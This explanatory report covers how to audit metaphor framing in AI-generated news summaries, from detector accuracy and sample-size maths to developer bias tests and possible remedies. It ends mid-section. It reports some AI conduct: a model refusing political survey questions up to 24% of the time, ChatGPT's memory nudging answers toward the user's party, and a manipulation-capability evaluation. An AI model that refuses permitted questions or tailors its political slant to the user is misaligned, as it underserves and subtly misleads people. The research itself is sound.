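Researchers usually report agreement between coders as Cohen's kappa, (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two coders who each mark 16% of words at random will agree on 73% of them, mostly because both leave most words unmarked. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is about 0.81. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 for MIPVU. If 16% of words are metaphorical, roughly the rate in news, trained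 coders agree on about 93% to 97% of words. This is good agreement, but the work is slow, and an audit of AI output would need far more text than a few linguists can mark.

Coders who mark single words will miss a concept-level frame, however careful they are. In the earlier report on the senator's childcare plan, a coder would mark "slipped", but the report would still present the election as a contest if that word were removed.

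### From word pairs to whole texts

*How Metaphors Impact Political Discourse* (Prabhakaran, Rei and Shutova, 2021), an early attempt to detect political metaphors automatically, shows how much the result depends on the definition of a metaphor. It used a small neural network to search about 85,000 Facebook posts by American politicians. The network scored pairs of words, such as "cure" and "crime", from 0 to 1, and pairs that scored at least 0.7 counted as metaphors.

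The researchers avoided detectors trained on the Amsterdam corpus because it contains so many worn-out metaphors, including prepositions. They counted a metaphor in only 17% of posts, whereas under MIPVU almost any post longer than a sentence or two would contain one. Both counts are legitimate, but we can't interpret a claim that AI text is "more metaphorical than journalism" without knowing which definition it uses.

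A detector that sees only two words also misses context, so it must give "drain" and "swamp" the same score whether the post is about wetlands or corruption in Washington. The part that handled verbs was right on 75% of a test set of only 65 pairs, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

The study found that Democrats used more metaphors in the three months after they lost the 2016 election, and that posts with more metaphors drew more comments, shares and likes. People also comment on posts that annoy them, so the higher engagement isn't evidence of persuasion.

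Large language models can read the whole text. Fuoli and colleagues tested ten of them on 94 film reviews in which people had marked 2,599 metaphorical expressions, counting a metaphor of several words as one expression. They scored the models by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's markings that were right) with recall (the share of the human-marked expressions it found).

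A version of GPT-4.1 mini that the researchers had trained on most of the reviews did best, with a median F1 of 0.79. OpenAI's o3 reached 0.76 with a few explained examples and 0.73 with instructions alone. If about a tenth of the words belong to metaphors, an F1 of 0.79 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77, somewhat below the 0.85 that human coders reached on these reviews. All these models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

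The best model's errors are more worrying than its score. Two of the researchers examined its mistakes in 19 reviews and found that it most often missed metaphors because they were highly conventional, as in "the very near future" or a life "spent" in seclusion. This is a problem for an audit of AI summaries, which probably keep familiar metaphors more often than fresh ones. A detector like this might flag a "plague" of shoplifting but miss "pressure" on schools.

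Metaphors are also hard to identify in Chinese because word boundaries are often unclear and a compound can contain a metaphor, according to *A Reproducible Multi-Architecture Baseline for Token-Level Chinese Metaphor Identification* (2026). *Cross-Dataset Stability of Expert-Informed Skill Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Chinese Metaphor Identification* (2026) describes a simpler task, in which a model applies some of MIPVU's principles to decide whether a whole sentence is metaphorical. The share of metaphorical sentences in a Chinese chatbot's answers couldn't be compared with the share of metaphorical words in an English chatbot's answers.

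### Water, war and vermin in 400,000 tweets

The closest thing to a ready-made tool for detecting political metaphors comes from *When People are Floods*, which searched 400,000 American tweets about immigration for metaphors from seven source domains: animals, vermin, parasites, water, war, commodities and physical pressure.

Every tweet gets two scores for each domain. For the first, GPT-4o lists the metaphorical words and assigns them to domains. The score is the number of words in the domain divided by ln(n + 1), where n is the number of words in the tweet, so one water word in a six-word tweet scores 1/ln 7, or 0.51. For the second, a smaller model measures how close the tweet's meaning is to short sentences such as "They flood in" and "They pour in". The researchers wrote these sentences because comparing tweets with the word "water" favoured literal uses, such as migrants crossing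 the sea. They add the two scores, so a tweet can score for water without containing any water words.

To check the results, they had about eight people judge each of 1,600 tweets. They told people to say yes if the language reminded them of how people talk about, say, vermin, even if they couldn't point to specific words. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, compared with 0.67 between two of the researchers in a pilot. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They treated the disagreement as information and used the share of people who saw a metaphor as the standard. That seems right to me, since one reader can miss a metaphor that is obvious to another, but it limits how accurate any detector can appear.

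Given one tweet that at least 30% of its judges found metaphorical and another that fewer did, the combined score ranks the first higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold of 80% of judges, this rises to 87%. So the method is decent at finding blatant metaphors but mediocre at subtle ones. It also works better in some domains than others. At the 30% threshold, it ranks 89% of pairs correctly for water but only 65% for physical pressure, which suggests that it would catch "pouring" more reliably than "pressure" in the sentence about schools.

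It is less clear how much the comparison with short sentences helps. It improved the ranking for every model, but with GPT-4o it lowered the correlation between the scores and the share of judges who saw a metaphor, from 0.53 to 0.48. That drop wasn't statistically significant.

Conservative authors scored higher than liberals in all seven domains, most clearly for war and water. Among conservatives, the more extreme authors scored higher in every domain. Among liberals, the more extreme ones scored lower for water and commodities but higher for animals, vermin and parasites, which is surprising if the metaphors express hostility to immigrants.

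People who write high-scoring tweets often don't endorse the metaphor, because the method measures only whether the metaphor is present. The researchers read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets in each domain. Some used the metaphor straightforwardly, but others lamented that the authorities "cage them like animals" or quoted conservatives to condemn them, and one called Melania Trump a tick.

AI summaries raise the same difficulty. A summary that attributes "a pack of wolves" to the sheriff would get much the same score as one that uses the phrase without attribution. To capture the difference, an auditor would have to record the speaker separately.

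### How well do models recognise frames?

Kappa matters even more for whole frames than for words. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) defines seven frames in American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic, such as public health failure and racial disparities, and compares several ways of finding them in 100 articles. These frames emphasise different aspects of the epidemic and needn't involve metaphor.

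| Coder | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, before discussing their answers | 86% | 0.57 |
| Two people, after discussing them | 95% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS | 80% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on 400 articles | 82% | 0.48 |
| Word counts (naive Bayes) | 83% | 0.28 |

The raw percentages are misleading because each frame appeared, on average, in only 20% of the articles. A program that never found any frame would be right 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero. Counting words beat GPT-OSS on raw agreement but was of little use for finding frames. Vocabulary is a better guide to an article's topic than to its framing. On the simpler question of whether an article was really about mpox, word counts reached a kappa of 0.90 and did better than all the generative models.

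Claude's results also varied by frame, from 0.95 for racial disparities and the stigma of the name "monkeypox" to 0.42 for epidemic preparedness, which covered both calls for action and resistance to it. The human coders also had trouble with preparedness until they talked it over. Giving a model feedback didn't produce the same improvement.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the models had to match labels one researcher made after the discussion. But Kunjar and colleagues are still right that somebody has to check a sample by hand before trusting any of these tools. The open models in particular reported many frames that weren't there.

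### A judge that reads the headline

If loaded phrasing sways the auditing model, the audit's results will partly reflect that model's own susceptibility to framing. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them invented. They then had four Chinese models rate how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, on five-point scales.

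Emotional headlines raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with a neutral headline, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. When the models also saw the article, this bias shrank by 54% to 80%, depending on the model.

The severity result deserves more attention than the misleadingness result. Headlines with a negative verb were also rated more misleading, but a model that calls a slanted headline misleading may be right. The severity ratings aren't plainly irrational either when the model sees only the headline, because it has no other information. The bias that remains after it reads the article is harder to justify. The study gives no margins of error for the size of these shifts, and its emotional headlines also used vaguer numbers, so emotion may not explain the whole effect. None of the headlines specifically tested metaphor.

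This problem is easy to fix, though. An auditor who wants a model to judge whether a summary exaggerates should also give the model the source article, and ask which metaphors the summary contains rather than how alarming it seems.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector goes wrong in a predictable way when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 5% of AI summaries contain a metaphor that wasn't in the article. A detector catches 80% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the others (its specificity). Here is what happens with 2,000 summaries:

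| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaphor changed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Metaphor not changed | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 175 alarms (about 46%) are correct. Someone who published the raw count would report that 8.75% of summaries change the metaphor, when only 5% actually do.

The count can be corrected if the error rates are known. The true share is (a + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), where a is the share of summaries flagged. Here, (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 gives back the 5%.

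Researchers also have to estimate the detector's error rates, which adds uncertainty. Suppose they tested it on 200 summaries known to be clean and it raised 10 false alarms. Its estimated specificity would be 95%, plus or minus about 3 points. If the true specificity were 92%, the corrected share would be about 1%, and if it were 98%, the share would be nearly 9%. With only 200 hand-checked summaries, the auditor can't tell whether the problem is trivial or almost twice as common as it seemed.

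It is usually better to have people read all 175 flagged summaries and a random sample of the rest. Reading the flagged summaries removes the false alarms, and the sample helps estimate how many changes the detector missed. In this example, only about 1 in 90 of the unflagged summaries contains a change, so the sample would need many hundreds of summaries to find more than a few.

### Looking for frames that aren't there

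All these methods start from the text, so counting the metaphors a chatbot uses won't reveal the ones it leaves out. For example, it might describe crime as a beast, a plague and a war, but never as a leak that somebody should repair.

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, offers a fixed checklist instead. Stone grouped 685 metaphors from a database called MetaNet, compared them with 82 studies of political language, and arrived at 49 frames. Of these, 22 are broad, such as war, journey and building, and 27 are narrower frames nested inside them, such as race and quest under journey. Stone designed the list for debates about AI policy, where "race" suggests speed and "war" suggests an enemy. An auditor who checks every text against the whole list also records zeros for the frames that never appear.

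The list is a proposal, though, and nobody has yet tested whether two coders would use it the same way. Some of Stone's classifications were close decisions, such as putting a metaphor that describes a nation's future as "the path of a boat" under journeys rather than vehicles. The metaphor of an "arms race" combines war and race. Using language models to apply the list is only an idea for the future.

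It also takes a lot of text to show that a frame is absent. Most of the 49 frames will be missing from any one summary, so a single summary tells us little. If a detector finds a frame in none of 300 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 1.25% if the detector misses a fifth of cases. A count of zero is informative when the same frame appears regularly in newspaper articles on the same events.

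An auditor who has only a list of metaphors will also miss some omissions. The Gulf War coverage that Entman described left out negotiation, which is a policy and not a metaphor. To notice that, the auditor would need a list of possible remedies as well.

### Which claims could a count support?

With today's tools, a careful team could support a claim such as "this model's summaries describe migrants as water more often than the articles do". Water is among the easiest metaphors to detect, and the comparison needs only one detector. But the team would have to check samples of both the summaries and the articles by hand, because a detector may make different mistakes on short summaries and long articles. If the true rate is 5% in both, but the detector's specificity is 95% for articles and 93% for summaries, the share it flags will rise from 8.75% in articles to 10.65% in summaries, and the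 model will seem to be adding metaphors when it isn't.

A claim that a model *favours* a metaphor needs more evidence, because the team would have to ask the model neutral questions many times. Claims about physical pressure, or about concept-level frames in general, would depend much more on human coders. Even an accurate count cannot show that readers changed their minds, which requires an experiment on people.

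A count of texts also doesn't show how many people saw them. A metaphor in 1% of summaries could reach almost nobody, or it could reach many people if one of those summaries appears above the search results on the day of a riot. Outsiders can collect summaries and count the metaphors in them, but they would need the company's records to know how many people read each one.

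## Can the effect on readers be audited?

Suppose a news app often writes "an epidemic of car theft" where the newspapers it summarises write "a rise in car theft". To find out whether "epidemic" changes what readers want, researchers would have to show both versions to people and compare their answers. The effect is probably small, so such an audit would need far more readers than most of the metaphor experiments described so far.

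### From a real summary to an experiment

An audit of the car-theft summaries could go like this:

1. Collect the app's summaries of car-theft stories along with the original articles, and pick out those that say "epidemic" when the article doesn't.
2. Write a second version of each summary that differs only in the metaphor.
3. Run a norming study with separate participants. Ask them what "epidemic" suggests should be done about car theft, and how well each policy on the answer list fits that idea.
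4. Publish the plan, including the main comparison, the coding of every answer and the rules for excluding people.
5. Give each reader one version at random.
6. Ask what they believe about the thefts, such as whether they will spread to other districts. Then ask which policy they prefer, such as hiring more officers or fitting immobilisers to older cars.
7. Ask again a month later.

The audit needs many summaries because a metaphor's effect probably depends on the text around it. If the effect varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 0.1 in Cohen's d, an experiment on a single summary estimates the average effect with a margin of error of at least about 0.2, however many people read it. With 100 summaries, the error from this variation falls to about 0.02.

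The norming study can show whether the metaphor has a clear entailment. The virus metaphor has a less clear one than the beast metaphor, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest this may be because people also talk about *fighting* viruses. "Epidemic" may have the same problem. If it makes some readers think of prevention and others of emergency powers, it could move the two groups in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

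Policies should be normed at the same time as the experiment, since the argument over neighbourhood watches began with a three-year-old rating. An auditor can avoid a similar argument by dropping, before the experiment starts, any policy that people rate near the middle of the scale.

In the same work, participants were more likely to choose policies listed first or last, so an auditor should randomize the order for each reader. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also had to exclude about one person in seven, either for entering the wrong completion code or for having already taken part in a similar study. An auditor should recruit extra people and avoid reusing the passage about the fictional city of Addison, which some participants may have already read.

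### What should the other version say?

"Rise" is a less alarming word than "epidemic". If readers of the two versions disagree, they may be responding to the alarm and not to the idea of contagion. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's survey on how severe different descriptions make crime seem also covered how metaphorical and how ordinary each one sounded. The first three columns are average ratings on a scale of about 100 points, and the last is the share who would choose that wording to describe a severe crime problem:

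| Wording | Severe | Metaphorical | Conventional | Would use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beast | 79.6 | 88.7 | 33.4 | 14% |
| Virus | 78.0 | 86.6 | 40.1 | 16% |
| Problem | 58.1 | 22.2 | 88.4 | 24% |
| Horrific problem | 81.3 | 29.2 | 73.3 | 46% |

Replacing the metaphor with "problem" also changes the wording's severity and familiarity. Even "horrific problem" is an imperfect match for severity, because participants placed it above both metaphors when they ranked the wordings instead of rating them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that vividness and emotional arousal change too, though they didn't measure either.

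These side effects matter less in an audit of the app, because the comparison text already exists. The app changed the newspaper's "rise" to "epidemic", and the auditor wants to know how that change affected readers. A change in their opinions counts even if "epidemic" caused it only by making car theft sound worse.

An auditor who wants to know why a metaphor changed readers' opinions needs more versions of the text. Suppose 50% of readers favour enforcement after reading "problem", 53% after "horrific problem" and 54% after "beast". Alarm alone could explain three points of the four-point rise from "problem" to "beast". Detecting the remaining point reliably would take about 39,000 readers for each version, so few auditors will ever separate the metaphor's effect from that of alarm for a single word. Comparing two metaphors is easier, since "beast" and "virus" are almost equally severe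 and equally metaphorical, but the gap between their results can be larger than the effect of either one.

### How many readers?

When the outcome is a percentage, the number of readers per version is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to choose a policy after each version. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

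In the recoded crime data, 34.0% of people who read the beast version and 29.6% of people who read the virus version chose enforcement. The two variances sum to 0.34 × 0.66 + 0.296 × 0.704, or 0.433, and the squared difference between the proportions is 0.044², or 0.00194. By the sample-size formula, detecting this difference would take about 1,750 readers per version, but the actual groups had 423 and 453.

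For an effect expressed as Cohen's d, the simpler formula is n = 2 × 7.84 / d². Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many readers.

| Effect to detect | Readers per version |
| --- | --- |
| d = 0.11 (average of all metaphorical frames) | 1,300 |
| 34.0% against 29.6% | 1,750 |
| d = 0.04 (average of word-level frames) | 9,800 |
| d = 0.03 (word-level frames, attitudes only) | 17,400 |

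Basing a study's sample size on a published effect is risky because published effects tend to be too large. Thibodeau and Boroditsky used their 2013 results to calculate that they needed 150 to 200 readers per metaphor. They recruited more than that, but when people chose between two policies, the gap was only 61.0% against 53.4%. Detecting a gap that small would have taken about 660 readers per metaphor.

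The cheapest way to reduce the number of readers needed is to ask people their opinions before they read and compare how much each group's answers change. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the audit needs about half as many readers. Asking the first question a few months earlier would reduce the risk that people repeat their first answer, which was Thibodeau and Boroditsky's objection to this design.

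The follow-up survey is the hardest part to afford. If an effect of 0.04 has halved after a month, detecting the remainder requires 39,200 readers per version to complete the follow-up. An auditor with a limited budget should probably contact readers again only if the first survey finds a larger effect.

### Showing that an effect is small

A test that shows each of two wordings to 200 readers would miss almost any effect a metaphor could plausibly have, because with support near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points either way. A developer whose model uses the word "epidemic" might run such a test, find no significant difference and announce that the word is harmless, but the result would not support that claim.

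Equivalence testing is the proper way to support the developer's claim. The auditor first states a limit, such as 2.5 points, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of 2.5 points or more towards the policy and the other to rule out an effect that large against it. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the effect is smaller than 2.5 points in either direction. In practice, the auditor calculates the 90% confidence interval for the effect and checks whether all of it lies between −2.5 and 2.5.

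In the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues, that interval runs from about −8 to 4 points, so the result would pass with a limit of 11 points but not 5.

Somebody has to choose the limit before seeing the data, and a developer could choose a generous one. It is better to start from the consequence that matters. If a fifth of voters see the app's summaries, and the auditor wants to rule out a shift of half a point among all voters, the effect on readers must be below 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 points. Here are the readers needed for an 80% chance of success, if the metaphor truly has no effect and support is near 50%:

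| Limit | Readers per version |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,700 |
| 2.5 points | 6,900 |
| 1 point | 42,800 |

Assuming no effect at all is also optimistic. If the metaphor moves readers by 1.2 points, the meta-analysis's estimate for attitudes, showing that the effect is under 2.5 points takes about 18,300 readers per version.

#### Twenty issues at once

Chatbots write about inflation, housing and war as well as crime, and a metaphor that doesn't affect opinion on one issue may affect it on another. Testing one metaphor on each of 20 issues, with 9,800 readers for each of two versions, would take 392,000 readings and cost $392,000 at the rate of $1 each paid in the Mechanical Turk crime studies. A large AI company could easily pay this, but most university researchers would need a major grant. Having each person read summaries on several issues would reduce the number of people needed,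 but it might make the purpose of the study obvious.

More tests also produce more false positives. If none of the 20 metaphors has any effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will reach significance at the 5% level. Requiring p < .0025 on each issue corrects for this but nearly doubles the number of readers needed, to about 18,700 per version.

A smaller study could spread 9,800 readers per version across all 20 issues and estimate only the average effect. That leaves 490 readers per version on each issue, too few to estimate the effect on any single issue precisely. The largest of the 20 estimates would typically be about d = 0.12 even if no metaphor had an effect. In that case, an auditor who published the "worst" issue would be reporting noise, so any issue that looks bad needs a second test on new readers.

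### Could models stand in for the readers?

Using a language model to simulate samples of readers this large can go badly wrong, as Bose (2026) shows in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Bose gave classic psychology experiments to language models, sometimes naming the experiment in the instructions and sometimes presenting it as a routine task. The framing experiment used gain-or-loss wording and tested only gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

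The effect below is the certain option's share of answers when the wording described gains, minus its share when the wording described losses. In people it is about 0.50.

| Instructions | Disease scenario | Invented scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine task | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Experiment named | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Experiment named, sceptical personality | −0.32 | −0.46 |

The "sceptical personality" was a single sentence telling the model it was sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. An auditor who changed a sentence or two of the instructions could therefore report no framing effect, an effect larger than the human one, or a large effect in the wrong direction.

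The effect was larger in the scenario Bose had invented, so memorisation of the published percentages doesn't explain the pattern. The model may have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show and produced that result when asked. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between the two columns could come from those particular stories.

The model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, so an effect could not show up, and the zeros in the top row don't show that the model is immune to framing either. Real readers disagree with one another, and an audit depends on some of them being close to changing their minds. Bose found a related problem in another experiment, where repeated answers from one model were far more alike than answers from different people. If a model's replies are that similar, ten thousand of them can't replace answers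 from ten thousand readers.

Models also refuse to answer some politically sensitive questions. When Bose asked the model to divide points between two groups, it declined up to 24% of the time, and the rate changed with the instructions. If a model refused more often after reading that migrants were "swarming", its remaining answers would not be comparable across framings.

None of this work tested metaphors, and a different model might do better. But showing that a simulation can predict a metaphor's effect on people would require comparing it with real experiments precise enough to measure an effect of 0.04, which are the experiments the simulation was meant to replace. Simulated readers are still useful for finding a confusing question, or a policy that fits both metaphors, before real people see the survey.

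Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when it tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1, the score fell within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model was tested on simulated targets rather than people.

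### What developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias, and both rely on a language model to grade the answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political positions. The grader scores every answer on five things:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
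- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

One of OpenAI's questions, about why the military isn't making the border safer, begins with a metaphor, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control". A model that repeated the word "invasion" might lose marks for amplifying the user's slant. But the milder conservative question on the same topic is about the costs of an open border with Mexico, so it differs in content as well as wording. If the model answers the two differently, the metaphor is only one possible reason. To test whether the metaphor made the difference, OpenAI would need a third question about using the military that doesn't mention an invasion.

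OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If 1% of all responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. The test also leaves out answers that depend on web search, so it would miss a frame shift between an article and its summary. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated in October, still refers to this evaluation and gives no newer scores.

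*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, covering 150 topics. A model might have to argue for the Republican health policy in one request and the Democratic policy in the other. The grader judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on the first measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

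Newer models score higher on the same test. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and Mythos 5 scored 94.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than its predecessor.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a model uses metaphor, because the method compares the two sides with each other and can't detect a metaphor that both share. If a model describes crime as a beast both when it argues for longer prison sentences and when it argues for shorter ones, the two answers are equally thorough and the pair passes. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, but none of the three measures scores this separately.

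The graders are also less reliable than their raw agreement suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. If about 90% of pairs are even-handed, two graders answering at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time, so the graders' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other only 85% of the time, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what even-handed means.

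### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers can usually reach a model most cheaply through its developer interface, which lets a program send thousands of questions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a large study of this general kind, with about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral and compared it with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The texts included opinion pieces and social media posts, so they would suit a count of metaphors, but the researchers measured only each text's position.

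The results of such tests can differ from what users see. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes a study in which researchers asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races and told them not to hedge. OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that a test through the developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

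A field audit from Princeton at least partly supports that objection. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in just 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The questions were gentler than "name one candidate", so the product's extra instructions may not fully explain the low rate.

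The Princeton team mainly wanted to know whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations changed its answers. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so each account submitted every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. This let the researchers subtract the ordinary variation between answers given under the same setting. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The analysis is preliminary and the shift is small, but a test through the developer interface would have missed it because that interface has no personal history to draw on.

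The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone hardly differed. The same design would work well for metaphors. An auditor could count how often ChatGPT uses "invasion" with people who used the word in earlier chats, with memory on and off. This would extend the POLI-SHIFT results from loaded questions to chat histories with loaded language. The audit would need more than 160 people if the metaphor is rare. Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it, and the hidden parts may not be typical.

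None of these tests, by developers or outsiders, counts metaphors or asks readers what they think afterwards. They measure which side a text favours.

### What stays out of reach

An outside team with enough money can already measure which metaphors a product uses in a sample of answers, and how much seeing a given metaphor once changes the average reader's opinion. Other questions are harder to answer, for different reasons.

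Even with better access to data, no experiment can show that a metaphor changed a particular person's mind, because each reader sees only one version and nobody can observe how they would have answered after seeing the other. The average effect also can't show how many readers changed their minds. If support is 52% with the metaphor and 50% without it, the metaphor may have moved 2% of readers towards the policy, or moved 12% towards it and 10% away.

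Intent is different because evidence about it exists, but the company holds it. An audit of outputs can show that a model uses a metaphor without being prompted to, but not whether someone wanted it there. For that, an auditor would need to see the instructions given to the model, the guidance for the people or models that graded its answers in training, and any internal discussion of the wording.

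The cumulative effect of months of private conversations is probably the most important gap, and access would help a great deal because companies can measure things in those conversations that outsiders can't. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was more than 5% on Election Day, roughly ten times the earlier figure. An outsider who assumed a constant rate would badly underestimate how many people were reading about politics just before they voted. The company could run a metaphor detector on the same kind of sample and publish the counts without releasing anyone's conversations,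 provided that someone independent could check the detector's mistakes.

Counts still wouldn't show an effect on opinion. To measure one, the company would have to assign some consenting users at random to a version of the model that avoids the metaphor, keep them on it for months, and survey both groups. A simple comparison of the groups would dilute the effect by including users who never reach an answer where the metaphor would appear. If only a fifth of users reach one, an effect of 0.04 on those users becomes 0.008 across the whole group, and detecting it takes 25 times as many people, or 245,000 completed surveys for each version.

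The company can avoid this by recording, in both groups, each time the ordinary model would have used the metaphor, even if the user saw the plain wording instead. The auditor can then compare only the people in these records, and 9,800 in each group is again enough. Outsiders can't reconstruct the records from the text on people's screens, because one group never saw the metaphor.

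## What can developers, newsrooms and regulators do about metaphor frames?

The simplest way to handle a loaded metaphor is to remove it. A developer can instruct a model to write "car thefts rose 12%" instead of "an epidemic of car theft", or have a second model rewrite every summary in plain language. This takes at most one extra request per summary. But it only works if models can undo a slant, and an experiment from September 2026 suggests that they are bad at this when they see only the slanted text.

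### Recognising a slant and undoing it

Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, had a model slant 60 English news articles in nine ways each while keeping the facts the same. The model added evaluative words, changed who was the grammatical subject of a sentence, or moved information up or down the article, each at three strengths. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models then read the resulting 540 articles. They had to say how each article was slanted and in which direction, and then rewrite it with as little slant as possible. These are the ranges across the three models, with detection scored by F1 as in the tests of metaphor detectors:

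| What was changed | Detection (F1) | Share of changes reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluative words | 0.39–0.60 | 4–8% |
| Grammatical subject | 0–0.42 | 6–9% |
| Order of information | 0.19–0.31 | 1–4% |

Even when a model had correctly named both the type and direction of the slant, it reversed only 75 of 1,052 changes (7.1%), compared with 4.9% when it had not. The rewrites kept the facts much better, scoring about 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic check of words and numbers.

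The models may be better editors than these results suggest, because they never saw the original articles and nothing in a reordered article reveals which paragraph used to come first. Liu also didn't ask human editors to try the task, so we don't know what a good score would be. Models did slightly better when they recognised the slant, but perhaps only because the strongest slants were both easier to identify and more often reversed. Kimi, which recognised the most slants, also reported a slant in three-quarters of the untouched articles.

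Liu didn't test metaphors specifically, and evaluative words are the closest of the three. An AI summary also has an available source, which Liu's articles lacked. A model can compare its draft with the source and, if the source used "rise" where the draft has "epidemic", restore the original word. That should be much easier than guessing how an unslanted version would have read.

### What readers lose

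Suppose an article says that a city has a housing bubble. A plain version might say that house prices have risen mostly because buyers expect them to keep rising, and that they could fall suddenly. An economist could check that version, but it takes a sentence to replace one word, and someone new to the subject may find it harder to picture. If Flusberg and colleagues are right that readers use metaphors to fill gaps in a text, the readers who know least about an issue lose the most when the metaphor is removed. A misleading metaphor would probably also affect those readers most.

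Paraphrasing a metaphor also requires choosing one meaning for it. "Epidemic" could mean that thefts are common, that they are rising quickly or that thieves are copying one another. A model that picks the wrong meaning adds a claim the writer never made.

Sometimes the metaphor itself is newsworthy. If a president calls migration an invasion, a summary that says the president "expressed concern about migration" leaves out something voters may want to know.

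The framing experiments measured opinions rather than comprehension, so they can't show how much understanding readers lose when a text is rewritten without metaphors. The benefit of such a rewrite is probably small, since a few metaphorical words hardly shift attitudes. It makes sense to remove metaphors that the model added, but much less sense to remove every metaphor from the source.

### Attribution, rival metaphors and warnings

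A summary can keep the phrase "pack of wolves" and attribute it to the sheriff. This adds a few words and gives readers a reason to discount the phrase, though it is still unclear how much they would. Reijnierse and colleagues attributed their crime metaphors to a mayor, but they had no version in which the reporter used the same metaphors, so their results don't show whether attribution helps. The model also has to name the right person, which the browser summaries didn't always do. Attribution isn't possible when the model came up with the metaphor itself.

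Another option is to offer two metaphors side by side: "Some officials describe crime as a beast to be caught, others as a virus to be traced to its source." The best evidence for this is Chong and Druckman's finding that competing messages neutralised each other when people received them together, but they didn't test metaphors. Two equally strong metaphors are hard to find. Even the beast and the virus are poorly matched, since people agree less about what the virus implies. A pair can also leave out a third possibility, as happened in the Gulf War debate. Someone has to choose the second metaphor, and including it makes the summary longer.

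Warnings look like the weakest of these remedies. In the writing-assistant experiments, telling people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't help, although those assistants supplied arguments rather than metaphors. Automatic warnings would also often be wrong, because false alarms can outnumber correct warnings when changed metaphors are rare. Readers would then have good reason to ignore them.

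### Asking the model to consider another wording

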